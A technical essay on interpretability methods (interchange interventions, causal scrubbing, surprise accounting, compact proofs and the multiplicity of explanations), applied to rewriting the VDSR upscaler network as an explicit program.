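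Interventions provide better evidence. In an interchange intervention, the tester runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its internal values with those from another input, the source. The tester makes the corresponding replacement in the program and compares the results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the theory behind this and include a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

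y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Two programs can return the larger of two positive numbers in different ways. A "switch" program records which number is larger and returns that one. A "difference" program records how far apart the numbers are, adds this to their sum and halves the result.

If the base input is (3, 5) and the source input is (9, 2), the source's values for y₁ and y₂ are 7 and 0. Putting them into the network's base run gives ½(7 + 0 + 8) = 7.5. In the difference program, the same swap replaces a difference of 2 with 7 and also gives 7.5. In the switch program, it changes the record to "the first number is larger", and the program returns 3. Only the difference program matches the network on this swap. In their example, Geiger and colleagues reduce the network to the switch program, which matches the network's normal outputs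 but not its output after this swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. An upscaler outputs pixel values on a numeric scale, so the comparison needs a measure of distance instead, which the theory allows. A natural choice would be the typical difference in grey levels between the two outputs after a swap.

### Causal scrubbing

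Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a researcher's hypothesis about which part of a network computes what. It swaps the network's internal values in ways that shouldn't hurt performance if the hypothesis is right. It replaces each value that matters with one from a randomly chosen input that should give the same value according to the hypothesis. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, it uses values from any input.

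For example, suppose a researcher believes that one unit only checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so replacing the unit's value for one list with its value for the other should not harm performance. If it does, the unit must do something else.

Redwood Research applied this test to a small transformer trained to check whether brackets balance. The model kept 88% of its performance under a hypothesis about which parts contribute to the answer, with some detail on how two of them work. It kept only 72% under a more detailed version. The team also tested explanations of how a small language model continues a repeated sequence of words. That model kept 35% of its performance under a simple explanation, and 86% after the team made several corrections to the explanation.

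In a later comment, one of the researchers admitted to being "pretty confused" about what these percentages mean, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. For an upscaler, the task might be to use only the rewritten program to design a patch that VDSR will upscale badly.

Replacing values with those from other inputs is also safer than the common shortcut of setting them to zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a language model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question,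 so the model relied on them even though they carried no apparent information about a particular city. A channel in VDSR might similarly supply a constant that later layers need, and zeroing it would spoil the picture even if the channel had nothing to do with edges.

### A swap test for edge angle

Suppose a rewritten program measures the angle of the edge at each pixel and smooths along it. If VDSR does the same, some combination of channels should record the angle, and later layers should use it. An investigator could test this at, say, layer 6:

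1. Draw straight edges at 36 angles, 5 degrees apart, each with several contrasts and amounts of blur.
2. Run them through VDSR and look for two weighted sums of the 64 channels that follow cos 2θ and sin 2θ, where θ is the angle. Doubling the angle gives edges at 0 and 180 degrees the same values, as it should.
3. Swap these two sums between edges with the same angle but different contrast. The output should barely change.
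4. Swap them between edges at 30 and 60 degrees. The program predicts that VDSR will now smooth the 30-degree edge as if it lay at 60 degrees and so blur it. Make the same swap in the program and compare the two images.
5. Repeat the swaps with randomly chosen sums of channels, and then with edges from real photographs.

The swap has to cover a block of positions, because one output pixel depends on 29×29 positions in layer 6. A long straight edge makes this simple, since its angle is the same along its length. VDSR still adds the original blurry picture at the end, so the swap affects only the correction.

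If the swap in step 4 changes VDSR's output at a pixel by 12 levels and the program's output by 10 in the same direction, the program has predicted most of the effect. If VDSR's output hardly changes, either the angle is stored elsewhere or the network does not use it. Repeating the test at other layers would help decide which.

Causal scrubbing allows swaps only between exactly equal values, and two edges in photographs almost never have exactly the same angle. The investigator could group angles into narrow ranges or use the generalised version that Redwood Research describes, which allows approximate swaps but has unsolved problems. The method also cannot separate two properties that always occur together. If every steep edge in the test pictures were also a strong one, a detector of strength could be mistaken for a detector of angle. The drawn edges in step 1 therefore vary each property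 separately.

Restricting step 2 to weighted sums is also important. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation between a network's values and a program's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they tested language models with random weights on working out which person in a sentence receives something. The models could not do the task, yet they passed every swap test when the translation was flexible enough, because the translation was effectively doing the task itself. An investigator should therefore also run the test on an untrained VDSR. If the angle test succeeds on that network too, its success on the trained one isn't evidence about what training produced.

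### Counting the cost of an explanation

A program could pass all these tests by copying VDSR's weights, so its length also has to count. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to measure this in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each of those results carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but a random OR outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) and the total falls to about 107 bits. The best explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Anything joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise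 remains. Checking the pattern of gates takes 23 bits, so the total is 23 bits.

By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation only if no other explanation takes fewer bits. At 16 bits per constant, RAISR's table takes about 1.7 million bits, whereas the nine-constant formula proposed to replace it takes 144. The formula could therefore agree with VDSR somewhat less closely and still be the better explanation. The exact totals depend on what a researcher considers possible beforehand. For example, the OR gate needs only one bit because the alternative was an AND gate.

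ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the network. That number can't exceed the size of the weights, about 21 million bits for VDSR. ARC could check every linear region of its ten-parameter network using about 40 bits, but for a single pixel of VDSR, the estimated number of regions has about 2,020 digits. Even at one bit per region, a case-by-case listing would far exceed the 21-million-bit limit.

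### Compact proofs

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to see whether it shortens a proof of the network's minimum accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks do this by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The table compares three ways to prove the minimum.

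| Proof | Calculations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check a small set of sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shortest proof in the table needs about 67 million times less calculation than trying every input, but it guarantees much less, partly because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the strength of the guarantee also measures how faithful the explanation is to the network.

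The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern, because a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

VDSR's twenty layers would make this worse. Suppose a rewrite of each layer shifts the final pixel by at most 0.1 grey levels. If the twenty errors are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.45 levels, which is just small enough for an output match, but in the worst case they add up to 2 levels, which is too large. A proof that the rewrite matches VDSR would have to rule out the worst case even if it never occurred in a real picture.

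ARC, which supported this work, considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks. It prefers estimates that treat errors as unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. On the same task, these estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy, though a newly discovered pattern can overturn them.

### Several explanations for one network

A rewritten VDSR could pass a demanding set of tests, but other programs might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

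They searched this network in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 different sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These sub-networks had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in all. Starting from two candidate recipes, they found 159 ways to locate a recipe in the hidden units, including at least one for each recipe. All 159 passed every swap test.

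As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one way to locate an algorithm. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not produce a unique answer either.

These networks handle only true and false values, and the swap tests check only whether each answer is right or wrong. A test on VDSR could compare thousands of pixel values after every swap, which should eliminate more candidates. But VDSR also has far more places where a variable could be stored, too many to check.

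Yavuz found a similar problem in language models with about a billion parameters. On a question about the villain opposing the main character of *The Lion King*, copying in 12 neurons' values from a simpler question changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Across three models, such swaps changed the answers to 28 questions. For 17 of them, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory.

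### Replies to the problem

Some of the alternatives are trivial variants of each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding an idle variable, or describing the same values in different coordinates, gives a new, equally faithful explanation. VDSR has many such variants. For example, its output stays the same if we double a channel's weights and bias and halve the next layer's weights for that channel, or if we reorder the channels.

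Other alternative explanations do compete with each other. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but reports that the alternative circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable. Further tests might therefore distinguish circuits that look equally good at first. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

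On a more practical view, several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists already accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the field's failures to explanations not being unique, and recommends presenting the whole set of equivalent explanations instead of an arbitrary one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests checking whether different methods produce equivalent descriptions, which doesn't require assuming that one of them is the truth.

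### What "the algorithm the network learned" can mean

VDSR is more accurately described by a set of programs that pass the same tests than by a single program. For example, RAISR's angle, strength and coherence can be calculated from the three sums a, b and c, and the sums can be recovered from those three values. If VDSR stored this information, a program using either set of variables would describe the network equally well, and whoever writes the program could choose the more readable set.

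It is also unclear whether "the same algorithm" refers to one trained network or to every retrained copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research in which small networks learned the same general algorithm in every training run but represented it differently depending on the random numbers at the start of training. If VDSR is similar, one program could describe every retrained copy in outline, but the channels that hold the edge angle would have to be found again in each copy.

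To check a claim that the rewritten program is the same algorithm, people need to know which file was downloaded, which channels hold each variable, which pictures and swaps were used in the tests, and how large the remaining differences were. If someone finds a rival program that passes the same tests, they can look for a picture or swap on which the two programs disagree and try it on VDSR.
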